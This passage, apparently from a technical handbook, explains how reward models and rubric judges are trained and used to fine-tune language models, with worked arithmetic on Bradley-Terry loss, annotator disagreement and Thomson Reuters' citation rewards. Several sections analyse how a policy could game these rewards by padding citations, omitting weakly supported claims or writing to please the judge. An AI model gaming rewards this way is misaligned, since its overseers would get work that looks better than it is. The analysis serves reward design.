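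Most of the argument for building a reward model applies to Thomson Reuters. Legal writing is hard for a program to check, the company has its own standard and thousands of experts who know it, and it plans further versions of its model that could reuse a grader. The third premise is weaker in its case. The company uses openly available models as judges, under licences it has examined, so it can avoid many of the problems of depending on a vendor without training a reward model. Chen and colleagues add that Thomson has overtaken the open models they used during development, and that their own models may replace them in later versions.

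## Training a reward model on comparisons

If the retailer trains a scalar reward model, it will need to choose prompts, sample responses to them, collect its managers' verdicts, fit a model to those verdicts, and normalise the scores. The programming is routine, since free software covers most of it, and most of the difficulty comes from the verdicts.

### Prompts, responses and verdicts

The prompts should come from real use, because a reward model is most reliable on questions like those in its training data. The retailer can draw on a million old conversations, which include complaints that head office staff would not have thought of. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, suggests 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, some real and some synthetic, with four to eight responses each.

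Most of the responses should come from the current policy, because the reward model will have to grade that policy's replies. If every pair compared a manager's polished reply with an old chatbot's, the reward model could predict the verdicts from style alone, and it would be little help with two replies in the same style. It also learns nothing from pairs of nearly identical responses. Developers therefore sample at several temperatures (the temperature sets how random the sampling is) or from several models. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), which covers a Chinese model, describes sampling from versions of the policy saved at different phases of supervised fine-tuning.

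*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) pairs a good text with a damaged copy, made by cutting the text off mid-sentence, shuffling its sentences or swapping in text from another example. These pairs are cheaper because they need no annotators, but a reward model can learn to spot scrambled text without learning anything about the task itself, such as handling refunds.

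For an ordinary pair, a manager sees the customer's message with two replies and picks the better one rather than marking each out of ten, because people use such scales differently. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, three legal experts marked the same 50 AI-written answers from 0 to 10. The two experts whose marks correlated most strongly (0.75) were also the furthest apart on average, by 2.14 points. They apparently agreed fairly well about which answers were better but used different parts of the scale. A comparison removes that kind of difference, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can still pick the same reply.

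Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons for a similar reason in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their annotators included both people and language models, and they saw no practical way to keep both on the same scale. They note, however, that separate scores have proved more effective elsewhere.

Comparisons lose information. If both replies promise the money before the photograph arrives, the manager still has to choose one, and a reply that breaches policy goes into the data as the better one. Cohere collects more from each prompt by having annotators rate two responses, and the ratings determine which is better. If the better one falls short of the top rating, the annotator rewrites it, and according to *Command A* the rewrite is also added to the preference pairs.

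### From choices to scores

Fitting a model to the verdicts requires a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly every developer uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each response to a prompt has a strength s, a positive number, and that the chance of a manager preferring response A to response B is A's share of their combined strength:

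P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A neural network can output negative numbers, so we write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. This is the assumption that DPO borrows: only the difference between two scores matters.

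Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to the reply that links to the upload page and −0.3 to the reply that asks for a photograph but gives nowhere to send it. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that a manager will choose the reply with the link three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1. Adding two gaps multiplies their odds. If the reply that promises the money at once scores another 1.1 lower, at −1.4, the odds that a manager will choose the linked reply over it are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

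Real managers' preferences may not form a consistent ranking. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its tone, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The reward model will fit the nearest consistent ranking and treat the preferences that don't fit as noise.

The best scores are those that make the managers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For one pair, with y⁺ the response that the manager preferred, the loss is

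−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A step of training then raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The slope of the loss shows that the push on each score equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite verdict. With a step size of 0.4, one verdict on the pair above has these effects:

| The manager prefers | Loss before | Push on each score | New scores | New prediction for the linked reply |
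|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply with the link | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.9 and −0.4 | 79% |
| The reply without it | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.0 | 62% |

This is a simplification, because a real training step changes the network's weights and therefore the scores of many other replies. That is how a model trained on a few thousand verdicts can score a reply that no manager has seen. It also means that a careless click against a preference the model has already learned changes the weights about three times as much as a correct one.

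If four managers label this pair and three choose the linked reply, the pushes cancel at a gap of 1.1, where three pushes of 0.25 to widen the gap balance one of 0.75 to narrow it. If all four choose the linked reply, the pushes never cancel, because a wider gap always lowers the loss further.

Adding 5 to the score of every reply about the kettle would leave the differences between the scores unchanged, along with the predictions, the loss and the pushes. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores for that prompt, and a reply to the kettle question that scores 0.8 may be no better than a reply about a late parcel that scores 0.3. This does not affect group-relative advantages, but it would matter if the retailer sent every reply scoring below zero to a person for review. Haque and colleagues avoid the related mistake of comparing policies on scores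 from separately trained reward models by using one shared reward model.

The last step is to normalise the scores, which puts them into a convenient range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends subtracting a running average so that the scores centre on zero. Haque and colleagues also divided by the spread and cut off scores more than three times the spread from the average, because a few extreme scores could push their small policies into writing incoherent text. The spread also matters when the retailer adds other rewards. A one-point bonus for the right purchase date will outweigh the reward model's scores if they mostly lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but will have little effect if they run from −10 to 10.

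### The network and the training run

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) explains that developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model because judging text takes broad language ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the network produces 4,096 numbers at each token, and the word-prediction layer turns these into a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. The developer replaces that layer with one that has a single output and 4,096 weights, then trains it together with some or all of the original network.

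The network produces an output at every token, but the standard method uses only the last one, because each output depends only on the tokens up to that point and only the last takes in the whole reply. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven models this way on a public set of 80,000 pairs, keeping a tenth for testing. Accuracy on the test pairs rose with model size, from 83.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 90.3% at 8 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. When the same models were scored halfway through each reply, they were right between 48% and 60% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

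Nikulkov's settings are typical, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ (which scales each change to the weights) and one pass, or epoch, through the data. The amount of data varies far more, from about 65,000 comparisons in OpenAI's early summarisation work to the millions used by some recent developers. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests 100,000 to 500,000 pairs.

Extra passes over the comparisons usually make a reward model worse. As the example with four managers showed, when the verdicts on a pair are unanimous, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss. A pair with only one verdict is unanimous by definition. On a repeat pass, the model can widen the gap further by recognising the customer's name or an odd phrase, which doesn't help it score new replies. *Command A* reports a collapse in the second epoch. Haque and colleagues ran two epochs but limited the training to reduce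 the risk of brittle reward patterns.

The handbook considers an accuracy of 68% to 75% on unseen pairs good, and warns that a higher figure often means the model has learned quirks of the annotation. Nikulkov's figures are much higher, perhaps because the pairs in that dataset differ more clearly. The achievable accuracy depends on how much the annotators agree. If one manager in four dissents on every pair, even a perfect reward model can predict a randomly chosen manager's verdict only 75% of the time.

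### When experts disagree

The law exams show how much experts can differ. *LEXam* reports a weighted kappa of 0.49 among its three experts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. One pair of experts had a kappa of 0.58, and the other two pairs each had 0.45. On average, two marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points. *LEXam* describes the agreement as "substantial", though by a common rule of thumb a kappa of 0.49 is only moderate.

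Unlike most annotators, the experts had a professor's model solution to every question and only had to judge how well each answer matched it. But the three experts, who were also co-authors of the study, got only brief instructions, and the sample of 50 answers was small, though marking it took each of them about ten hours. *LEXam* illustrates their disagreement with a dummy grader that gave every answer a 3. About half the time, it came at least as close as an expert did to the other two experts' average mark.

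Kardos-Nyheim cites the same kappa in describing how Thomson Reuters prepared its lawyers' judgements, and argues that experience can reduce consistency because two excellent lawyers may have refined different intuitions.

Thomson Reuters' first remedy was to make the question more exact. Its lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing which of the outputs would be more useful given the client's position, the legal system involved and how far the work had progressed. Such details can change the right choice. An indemnity clause deserves a prominent warning in most commercial agreements but is almost never the main issue in a non-disclosure agreement, so two lawyers with different contracts in mind could easily choose different outputs.

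The company also calibrated its annotators against worked examples and measured their agreement continuously. When agreement fell, it checked the task specification for faults before it checked the annotators. This seems right for the retailer too. If its managers disagree about whether a reply should offer a new kettle before mentioning a refund, the policy probably does not cover the point, and more labelling will not help until somebody decides it. However, Kardos-Nyheim gives no figures for agreement before and after calibration, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

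Annotators can also agree with one another and still apply the wrong standard. In an early OpenAI project, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models were mediocre too. For its 2020 work, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own.

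With three verdicts on every pair, the retailer's 5,000 verdicts would cover fewer than 1,700 pairs. The retailer would probably do better to give a few hundred pairs to several managers, to measure their agreement, and each remaining pair to just one.

### An average, a majority or an uncertainty

Clarification cannot resolve every disagreement. One support manager may prefer brisk replies and another warm ones, both for good reasons. How the retailer turns their verdicts into labels partly determines what the reward model learns.

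A majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict, so the reward model can't learn that annotators disagreed. Discarding disputed pairs also removes this information. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends three annotators per pair and drops pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. The policy will still produce responses that are hard to rank, and the reward model will have had no training on such comparisons.

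Keeping every vote should teach the reward model some uncertainty. A three-to-one split then leads to a gap of 1.1, as calculated above, and an even split to a gap of zero. The retailer can get the same effect with a *soft label*, which records the pair as 0.75 in favour of one reply. The loss becomes

−0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the gap between the two scores, and it is lowest when Δ is 1.1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the spread of labels in general, because when annotators disagree systematically, the spread is a far better estimate of the truth than any single vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings, and that they especially suit subjective questions on which people can legitimately differ.

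Experiments with reward models are less encouraging. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced similar score gaps for disputed pairs and for pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Four votes split three to one have the same average loss as one soft label of 0.75, so this result suggests that soft labels alone will not solve the problem. A likely explanation is that the reward model is trained on each pair only once and scores it mostly by its resemblance to others. If warm replies usually win, the model will score a warm reply much higher even where the managers were split.

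Even when the reward model captures the uncertainty, a single score for each reply represents it poorly. Two replies can have the same score because the managers strongly disagree about which is better, or because none of them minds which one the customer gets.

Pooling the labels also creates the danger that Kardos-Nyheim warns of, an averaged standard that is "vaguely acceptable to everyone rather than correct according to anyone". Suppose the two managers would score three replies like this:

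| Reply | Score from the manager who likes brisk replies | Score from the manager who likes warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Warm | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Halfway between | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If both managers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first prefers the halfway reply to the brisk one 31% of the time, and the second does so 77% of the time. When each labels half the pairs, the halfway reply beats the brisk one in 54% of verdicts and, by symmetry, beats the warm one equally often. A reward model that fits the pooled verdicts will therefore score the halfway reply highest, although it is neither manager's favourite. Its lead is only 0.16, but group-relative training usually divides each reply's score relative to the group mean by the spread of scores in the group. In a group of these three replies, the halfway one gets an advantage of 1.41, the same as it would get with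 a much larger lead.

A company, unlike the developer of a general-purpose assistant, can resolve this problem by choosing a house style. The retailer can tell both managers to label by that style, whatever they personally prefer.

### Cohere's recipe

*Command A* describes a Bradley-Terry reward model that Cohere trains with soft labels in two stages. The first stage uses about four million relabelled pairs and a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second uses about 350,000 higher-quality pairs and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the best data comes last and adjusts the model in smaller steps.

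Some second-stage labels reflect how strongly people preferred one response. Others come from ensembles of models, and when a label conflicts with the human annotation, Cohere moves it to the first stage. Gold-standard pairs get a fixed label of 0.999, and gold-standard ties get 0.5. With a label of 0.999, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' scores is 6.9, whereas a label of 1 would keep widening the gap indefinitely. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. The Yi-Lightning team also trained first on public preference data and then on its own human annotations, but it discarded pairs whose scores were too close.

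Cohere also uses its reward models outside reinforcement learning. The latest version of Command A writes responses, a reward model scores them, and Cohere uses the scores to create new preference pairs and supervised fine-tuning examples. Cohere then retrains the policy and repeats the process, keeping human-written responses for prompts on which the models do badly. For its multilingual work, Cohere has several specialised models answer each prompt and trains on the highest-scoring response. Human evaluators found that responses from language models could match or beat the human-written references in many multilingual datasets.

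The retailer could copy the two stages on a small scale. Five thousand verdicts are probably too few to teach a language model to judge replies from scratch, but the retailer could replace the first stage with a downloaded reward model, then use the verdicts to teach that model its own standard.

### Labels from AI models

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* says a human comparison costs $2 to $5 and an AI judge's about a tenth of that, with 85% to 90% agreement between the two. *LEXam* found that AI graders came quite close to its experts. It gave each answer the lowest of three models' marks and compared that mark with each expert's in turn. The AI mark was closer to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert it was compared with. But the AI graders were given the professor's reference solution, which a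 company's annotators usually won't have.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested how well AI labels work for training reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and found that adding more data helped little on its own. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million extra pairs with their original labels did not improve on the initial model.

The team therefore had people and language models check the labels together over eight rounds. In each round, people labelled a small "gold" set and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched the pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and had the language models label these next, with comparable human-labelled examples in the prompt. After about a million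 pairs, they let the system run without people. The team kept a pair if the reward model's prediction matched its existing label, and otherwise let the language models decide.

This left 26 million pairs, and the best resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, beat 70-billion-parameter open reward models on public benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on the 14 million rejected pairs and added them back. The model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of those labels must have been the wrong way round.

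Their smaller experiments measured the human and AI contributions separately. Filtering extra pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than unaided AI filtering did. Human annotators also did better with help. The gain was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 with notes on what a good response to that particular request should contain, and 3.2 with search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure.

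The retailer should therefore have its managers judge fewer replies, more carefully, with the order record and refund policy open beside them. It can then use those judgments as examples for an AI labeller. The automatic stage accepts a label without further checks whenever it matches the reward model's ranking, so any mistake shared by the public data and the reward model will remain.

### Scoring the steps

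All the labels so far apply to a whole response. A step-level or *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, so it can credit a policy for finding the purchase date even if it then applies the wrong rule. Step-level labels take people a lot of work to produce, and developers often generate them automatically.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-PRM*, built a process reward model for finance from only 3,000 examples. They took questions from CFLUE, a Chinese financial benchmark with analyses written by experts, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through them step by step. Each step received three scores. The first was the share of eight continuations from that step, generated by another model, that reached the right answer. The second was a language model's rating of the quality of the reasoning. The third measured accuracy by checking the step against the known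 answer and against financial facts extracted from the experts' analyses. Steps with a combined score above 0.5 were labelled good. The whole response also received a label, based on whether the final answer was right and how many of the relevant financial terms it covered.

The rules for combining scores are lenient. The highest of a step's three scores gets the most weight, so a step with a perfect score for quality and zero for the other two scores 0.58 overall and counts as good. A whole response with the wrong answer also counts as good if it mentions more than five-sixths of the relevant terms. These labels could train a policy to write fluent steps and include the relevant terms.

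Even so, the results favour Fin-PRM. Zhou and colleagues used several reward models to pick 1,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and compared the accuracy of the resulting policies on CFLUE:

| How the examples were picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.3% |
| At random | 43.8% |
| Mathematics reward model, 7 billion parameters | 56.5% |
| Mathematics reward model, 72 billion parameters | 57.1% |
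| Fin-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 58.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any process reward model at all. Specialising in finance added 1.7 points over a mathematics model of the same size and 1.1 points over one ten times larger. Adding Fin-PRM's scores to a simple check of the final answer during reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.3 points on each of two financial benchmarks, to 70.5% and 62.8%. The abstract's figure of 5.2% seems to be the average relative gain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even 3,000 examples took many resources to make, and that a fixed store of financial facts will go out of date as regulations change.

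Nikulkov's study presents a way to score steps without labelling them. The method still uses ordinary preference pairs but adds two penalties to the loss, one for scores partway through a response that differ from the final score and one for sudden jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. These penalties make the score at each token a forecast of the final score. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be, the score drops sharply at the mistake. The largest model's accuracy halfway through a response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and its accuracy on full responses did not fall.

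These forecasts are still much worse than real step labels at finding errors. On a test of mathematical reasoning, Nikulkov reports an average score of 44.9 out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way, against 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labelled steps. The comparison is unequal because the models differ in size. But the method needs no extra labels, and the retailer could use it to find the sentence where a reply went wrong.

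## Reward models and judges that grade against written criteria

Suppose the retailer extends its return period for unwanted goods from 30 days to 60, and a customer asks to return an unopened toaster after 40 days. Under the old policy, managers preferred polite refusals, and a scalar reward model trained on their verdicts might score a refusal 1.1 higher than an acceptance. It will still do so after the change, and each training update will make the assistant more likely to refuse a customer who is now entitled to a refund.

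The retailer cannot find the 30-day rule inside the reward model and edit it, because the rule is spread over billions of weights and mixed with everything else that distinguished the preferred replies. Relabelling the old data is also slow, because a preference pair records which reply a manager chose but not why. Someone would have to reread each pair about a late return and decide whether the manager chose the reply for its deadline or its tone. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardAnything* that a reward model trained on choices without reasons may also learn to reward something irrelevant, such as length, and that correcting this often takes new preference data.

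The alternative is a grader that takes its criteria as input at run time. Yu and colleagues write its score as S(P, Q, X), where Q is the prompt, X is the response, and P is a principle in plain language, which an ordinary reward model lacks. If P is the refund policy, the next score should reflect the policy's current wording.

### Criteria in the input

A scalar reward model can take a written criterion as input even though it outputs only a score, while a generative one can write a fluent assessment based on a standard fixed in its weights. *RLBFF* turns people's written comments into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. It then trains reward models to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle, and users can specify their own principles at run time. Given the same amount of data, these models can outperform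 Bradley-Terry models. On public benchmarks, they scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, where they ranked first in September 2025.

A grader may ignore a policy even when it is in the input. If every training example contains the same 30-day policy, the grader can fit the labels just as well without using it. The training data therefore has to vary the criteria, ideally so that the same two replies get opposite verdicts under different rules. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles for this purpose, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style.

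They also built a benchmark, RABench, from 50 of the principles and responses by ten language models. Four language models scored and ranked the responses, and people kept the 1,002 rankings they considered valid. Existing reward models generalised poorly to the benchmark. RABench can show that a reward model follows instructions, but because its labels come from prompted judges, it is poorly suited to showing that a trained grader understands instructions better than a prompted one does.

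The retailer could run its own smaller test by taking 100 pairs of replies about returns made between 30 and 60 days after purchase, scoring them under both policies, and counting how often the preferred reply changes. A grader that picks the same reply under both policies has memorized the old rule.

Databricks introduced a trained grader of this kind, the promptable reward model PGRM, in August 2025, in a post titled *Judging with Confidence*. Such a model appeals to vendors because one set of weights could grade against both a retailer's refund policy and a bank's complaints policy, whereas a reward model with a fixed standard would need retraining for each customer.

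### Teaching a grader to write its verdict

A generative reward model is a language model, so a company can train it with the same kind of reinforcement learning it uses on the policy. The reward model's written assessment takes the place of the policy's response, and a simple checker compares the verdict with a human label.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter generalist reward model. Given a question and one or more responses, the model writes down the principles it will apply, criticises the responses, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It receives a reward of +1 if the response labelled best scores higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. If there is only one response, its score must equal the label to earn the +1.

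Suppose the model writes eight assessments of the two kettle replies that ask for a photograph, and six of them give the higher score to the reply with the upload link, as the managers did. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct assessment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The update makes everything in the six correct assessments more likely, including any remarks that didn't affect the verdict.

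The method's main weakness is that the reward depends only on the verdict, so with two replies an assessment that reasons badly still earns the reward about half the time. Comparing four replies would cut the rate for a random guess to one in four at most. The DeepSeek team had a related problem in an earlier stage, when it fine-tuned the model on sampled assessments that had reached the right verdict. For some examples the team put the right answer in the prompt, and the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

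Yu and colleagues give their reward model a more detailed reward, with 85% based on accuracy and 15% on the format of the assessment. The accuracy part gives a larger penalty for misordering two responses when the true gap between them is larger. If three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two brings a larger penalty than swapping the bottom two. The resulting model, RewardAnything, matched or beat the best earlier results on a conventional benchmark when its input included one well-defined principle.

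How much do the written principles themselves contribute? Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested this before training their model, on a set of difficult chat comparisons:

| Grader | No principles | Its own principles | Selected principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-4o wrote the principles, and the team selected those that had led it to the correct verdict. Some of the gain in the last column therefore comes from using the answers to select the principles. Even so, the weaker grader gained 8.9 points and the stronger one only 1.7, so a company that runs a small model as its judge probably has more to gain from careful criteria than one that pays for a large model.

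A generative grader can also assess the same response several times and add up the scores. This doesn't help a scalar reward model, because it returns the same number each time. Liu and colleagues compared models of up to 671 billion parameters and found that repeated sampling could improve their 27-billion-parameter model more than increasing its size would. They also trained a small extra reward model to recognise poor critiques and leave their scores out of the total. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation during training, though. At 32 assessments each, the retailer's 800,000 responses would need 25.6 million assessments, so the retailer might reserve the method for labelling data or for a final evaluation.

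### Scoring one response or choosing between two

A *pointwise* grader scores each response separately, while a *pairwise* grader picks the better of two. People find comparing responses easier than scoring them, as the law examiners' marks suggested, and many benchmarks for graders consist of such comparisons. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for every response in a group.

A pairwise grader can supply those numbers if it compares every response with every other and counts the wins. With 16 responses to a prompt, that takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores. The retailer's whole training run would take six million comparisons, or twelve million if the grader judges each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first response. The grader's verdicts may also be circular, as the managers' can, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

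NVIDIA's less compute-intensive solution compares each response with one fixed response, which takes only 16 comparisons. But if the grader outputs only a win or a loss, the policy stops learning once its responses win every time, because all 16 rewards are then the same.

Pointwise scores avoid these problems but produce ties. Sixteen replies can't all get different marks on a ten-point scale, so some will tie even when one is better. Repeated sampling helps because the sum of four scores has 37 possible values instead of ten. Pointwise labels are also expensive and noisy. DeepSeek's training method doesn't need them because it requires only that the preferred response score highest, so ordinary preference pairs are enough. But as with the Bradley-Terry model, this doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so a grader that later sees replies one at a time may score one too high and the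 next too low.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between graders' benchmark scores and their usefulness in reinforcement learning partly to the dominance of pairwise evaluation. Their generative reward model, CE-RM, scores each reply separately (pointwise) against unified criteria. Pointwise scoring benefits from unified criteria because a grader that generates new criteria for each reply could score one on accuracy and another on warmth, and the difference between the two scores would then mean very little.

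### Thomson's expert rubrics

A company can do all of this without training its own grader. Thomson Reuters wrote down its criteria and had openly available models apply them. Chen and colleagues list 25 rewards for Thomson; 17 use a judge and eight use a program. The company's experts compared outputs to calibrate the judges, and the team screened out judges whose scores varied too much by chance.

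For everyday legal work, experts wrote questions like those they would actually ask, each with a clear expectation of the right answer. They also refined the rubrics, one for each type of task. The rubric for drafting covers fidelity to the specification, structural completeness, substance and authority, and drafting precision. Each rubric has four to six criteria, and the judge scores each criterion from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues avoid a single overall score because it forces the judge to weigh one quality against another, and the judge may weigh them differently each time it scores the same response.

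The scores still have to become one reward. The ordinary average adds n scores and divides by n. Thomson Reuters uses the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the nth root. Here are two imaginary drafts of a contract:

| | Fluent draft | Solid draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the specification | 7 | 5 |
| Structural completeness | 7 | 5 |
| Substance and authority | 1 | 5 |
| Drafting precision | 7 | 5 |
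| Ordinary average | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 5.0 |

With the ordinary average, the fluent draft scores higher even though its legal substance is worthless, so training would make such drafts more common. With the geometric mean, the solid draft scores higher. Thomson Reuters then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. If a score of 1 maps to 0 and a score of 7 maps to 1, the fluent draft gets 0.55 and the solid one 0.67.

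The geometric mean offers only limited protection. If the judge gave the fluent draft a 2 for substance, its geometric mean would rise to 5.1 and it would win again. Adding criteria also weakens the protection. With six criteria, a draft with five 7s and a 1 also has a geometric mean of 5.1, just ahead of a draft with six 5s. Because the scale starts at 1, even the lowest score can't bring the product to zero.

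Chen and colleagues therefore apply pass-or-fail gates for outright failures after the averaging. A response that is not a draft of the requested type of document gets zero, however well it reads. The retailer could add a gate that fails any response promising money before the photograph arrives, since clarity doesn't make up for breaking the policy.

The judge that applies these rubrics cannot look anything up, so it grades the quality of the legal reasoning and leaves factual correctness to other rewards. Working from memory, it would probably miss many invented cases, which a program with access to a legal database can find. A lawyer might still find this division strange, because an argument based on an invented case is not a good argument.

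### Claims and citations

The factuality reward starts by breaking a report into separate claims, each reworded so that it makes sense alone. A judge then compares each claim with the documents cited in the same paragraph. Claims that lack support get a second chance, because a claim may follow from others that the judge has already verified. Each claim ends with one of five verdicts, and the reward is the average of their weights:

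| Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|
| Entailed by the source | 1.0 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| Uncited | 0.1 |
| Cited source is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Contradicted by the source | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues give an example of a passage with four claims. The first has no citation but follows from the second, which its cited source supports, so both count as entailed and score 1. The third contradicts its source and scores 0, and the fourth cites an irrelevant source and scores 0.05. The reward is the average of the four scores, about 0.51.

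These weights encourage a policy to add citations even when they are unlikely to support the claim. An uncited claim scores 0.1. An irrelevant citation lowers that score by 0.05, while a supportive one raises it by 0.9. If a citation will turn out to be either supportive or irrelevant, adding it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of support is better than one in 19. A policy trained on this reward should learn quite early to cite almost every claim, and only later to choose its sources well.

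The training results were largely as expected from the arithmetic. In the smaller Thomson model, uncited claims fell from about 13% to 1%, with nearly all of the drop occurring by the midpoint of the training stage. Irrelevant citations fell only from 19% to 14%. Entailed claims rose from 47% to 65%, so the policy learned to do more than avoid uncited claims, but the share of contradicted claims ended close to where it started.

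Averaging over claims also rewards leaving out weakly supported ones. If a report has two fully supported claims and one partly supported claim, deleting the third raises its factuality score from 0.83 to 1, even if the client needed that information. A separate completeness reward discourages this by checking the report for points that experts marked as required or helpful. A model could also raise the average by padding the report with safe, easily supported claims, but this should lower two other rewards, which assess whether each claim is relevant and whether removing each sentence would change the advice.

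Programs handle four more properties of the citations. They check whether each cited authority exists in a database, whether a written citation and its link lead to the same document, and whether the format is right. The fourth reward, diversity, discourages a policy from citing one reliable source over and over:

D = (number of different sources) / (sum of √n over those sources)

where n is the number of times the response cites a source. If it cites one source once and another twice, D is 2 / (1 + √2), or about 0.83. Simply dividing the number of different sources by the number of citations would give 0.67, so the square root makes occasional repetition cheaper. A response that cites a single source nine times gets 0.33.

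The formula measures repetition more than breadth. A response with one citation gets the same perfect score as one that cites ten sources once each. In the example with two sources, adding a third and citing it once raises D to 0.88, whether or not the new source is useful. The reward therefore depends on the factuality judge to catch citations added only to raise the score.

For the large model, the judges ran on 32 processors alongside the 208 to 224 that trained the policy, so grading took only about 13% of the processor-hours used for reinforcement learning.

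The rewards' effect on the model is harder to measure. Training on complete research tasks raised its factuality score from 0.62 to 0.80 and its completeness score from 0.71 to 0.79, while conciseness fell from 0.48 to 0.45. The factuality judge in that evaluation works much like the one used in training, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that such judges score highly. Human experts, who provide a better check, preferred the finished model's answers in 54% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Sol's answers in 33%. Their preferences reflect every stage of Thomson's training, including DPO, so they don't isolate the effect of the rewards, but they make it less likely that the judges' scores rose at the expense of real quality.

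### Trained weights or a good prompt

Thomson Reuters' success with prompted judges doesn't show whether trained ones would have done better. The general arguments for rubrics also leave open whether to train the judge. In Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy generates answers, receives rubric-based scores and learns from them immediately, and how well this works depends on the rubric's quality. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, argues that a rubric written for each prompt gives a more reliable reward because it specifies the evaluation in detail. Both support giving the judge detailed criteria instead of vague ones, but a company could also train the judge on those criteria.

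The clearest evidence for training a grader comes from comparisons between models of the same size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, for example, the policy reached a higher peak with the trained grader. Bridgewater also gained from training after written instructions had stopped helping, although it was training a model to do the task rather than grade it. Specialised data can also make up for size. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, found that reward models trained on general preferences struggle to judge answers that must stay faithful to retrieved documents. They used about 4,000 preference pairs to train reward models of up to 24 billion parameters, which outperformed much larger general-purpose ones. That result shows the value of suitable training data, but it doesn't show whether a trained reward model would beat a strong judge with a good rubric.

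Against a larger prompted model, the advantage of training is much less certain. DeepSeek's paper collects published results on four benchmarks, three of which are shown here with the overall average:

| Grader | RewardBench | Human preferences (PPE) | RMB | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, trained | 94.1 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, trained | 92.0 | 59.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
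| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

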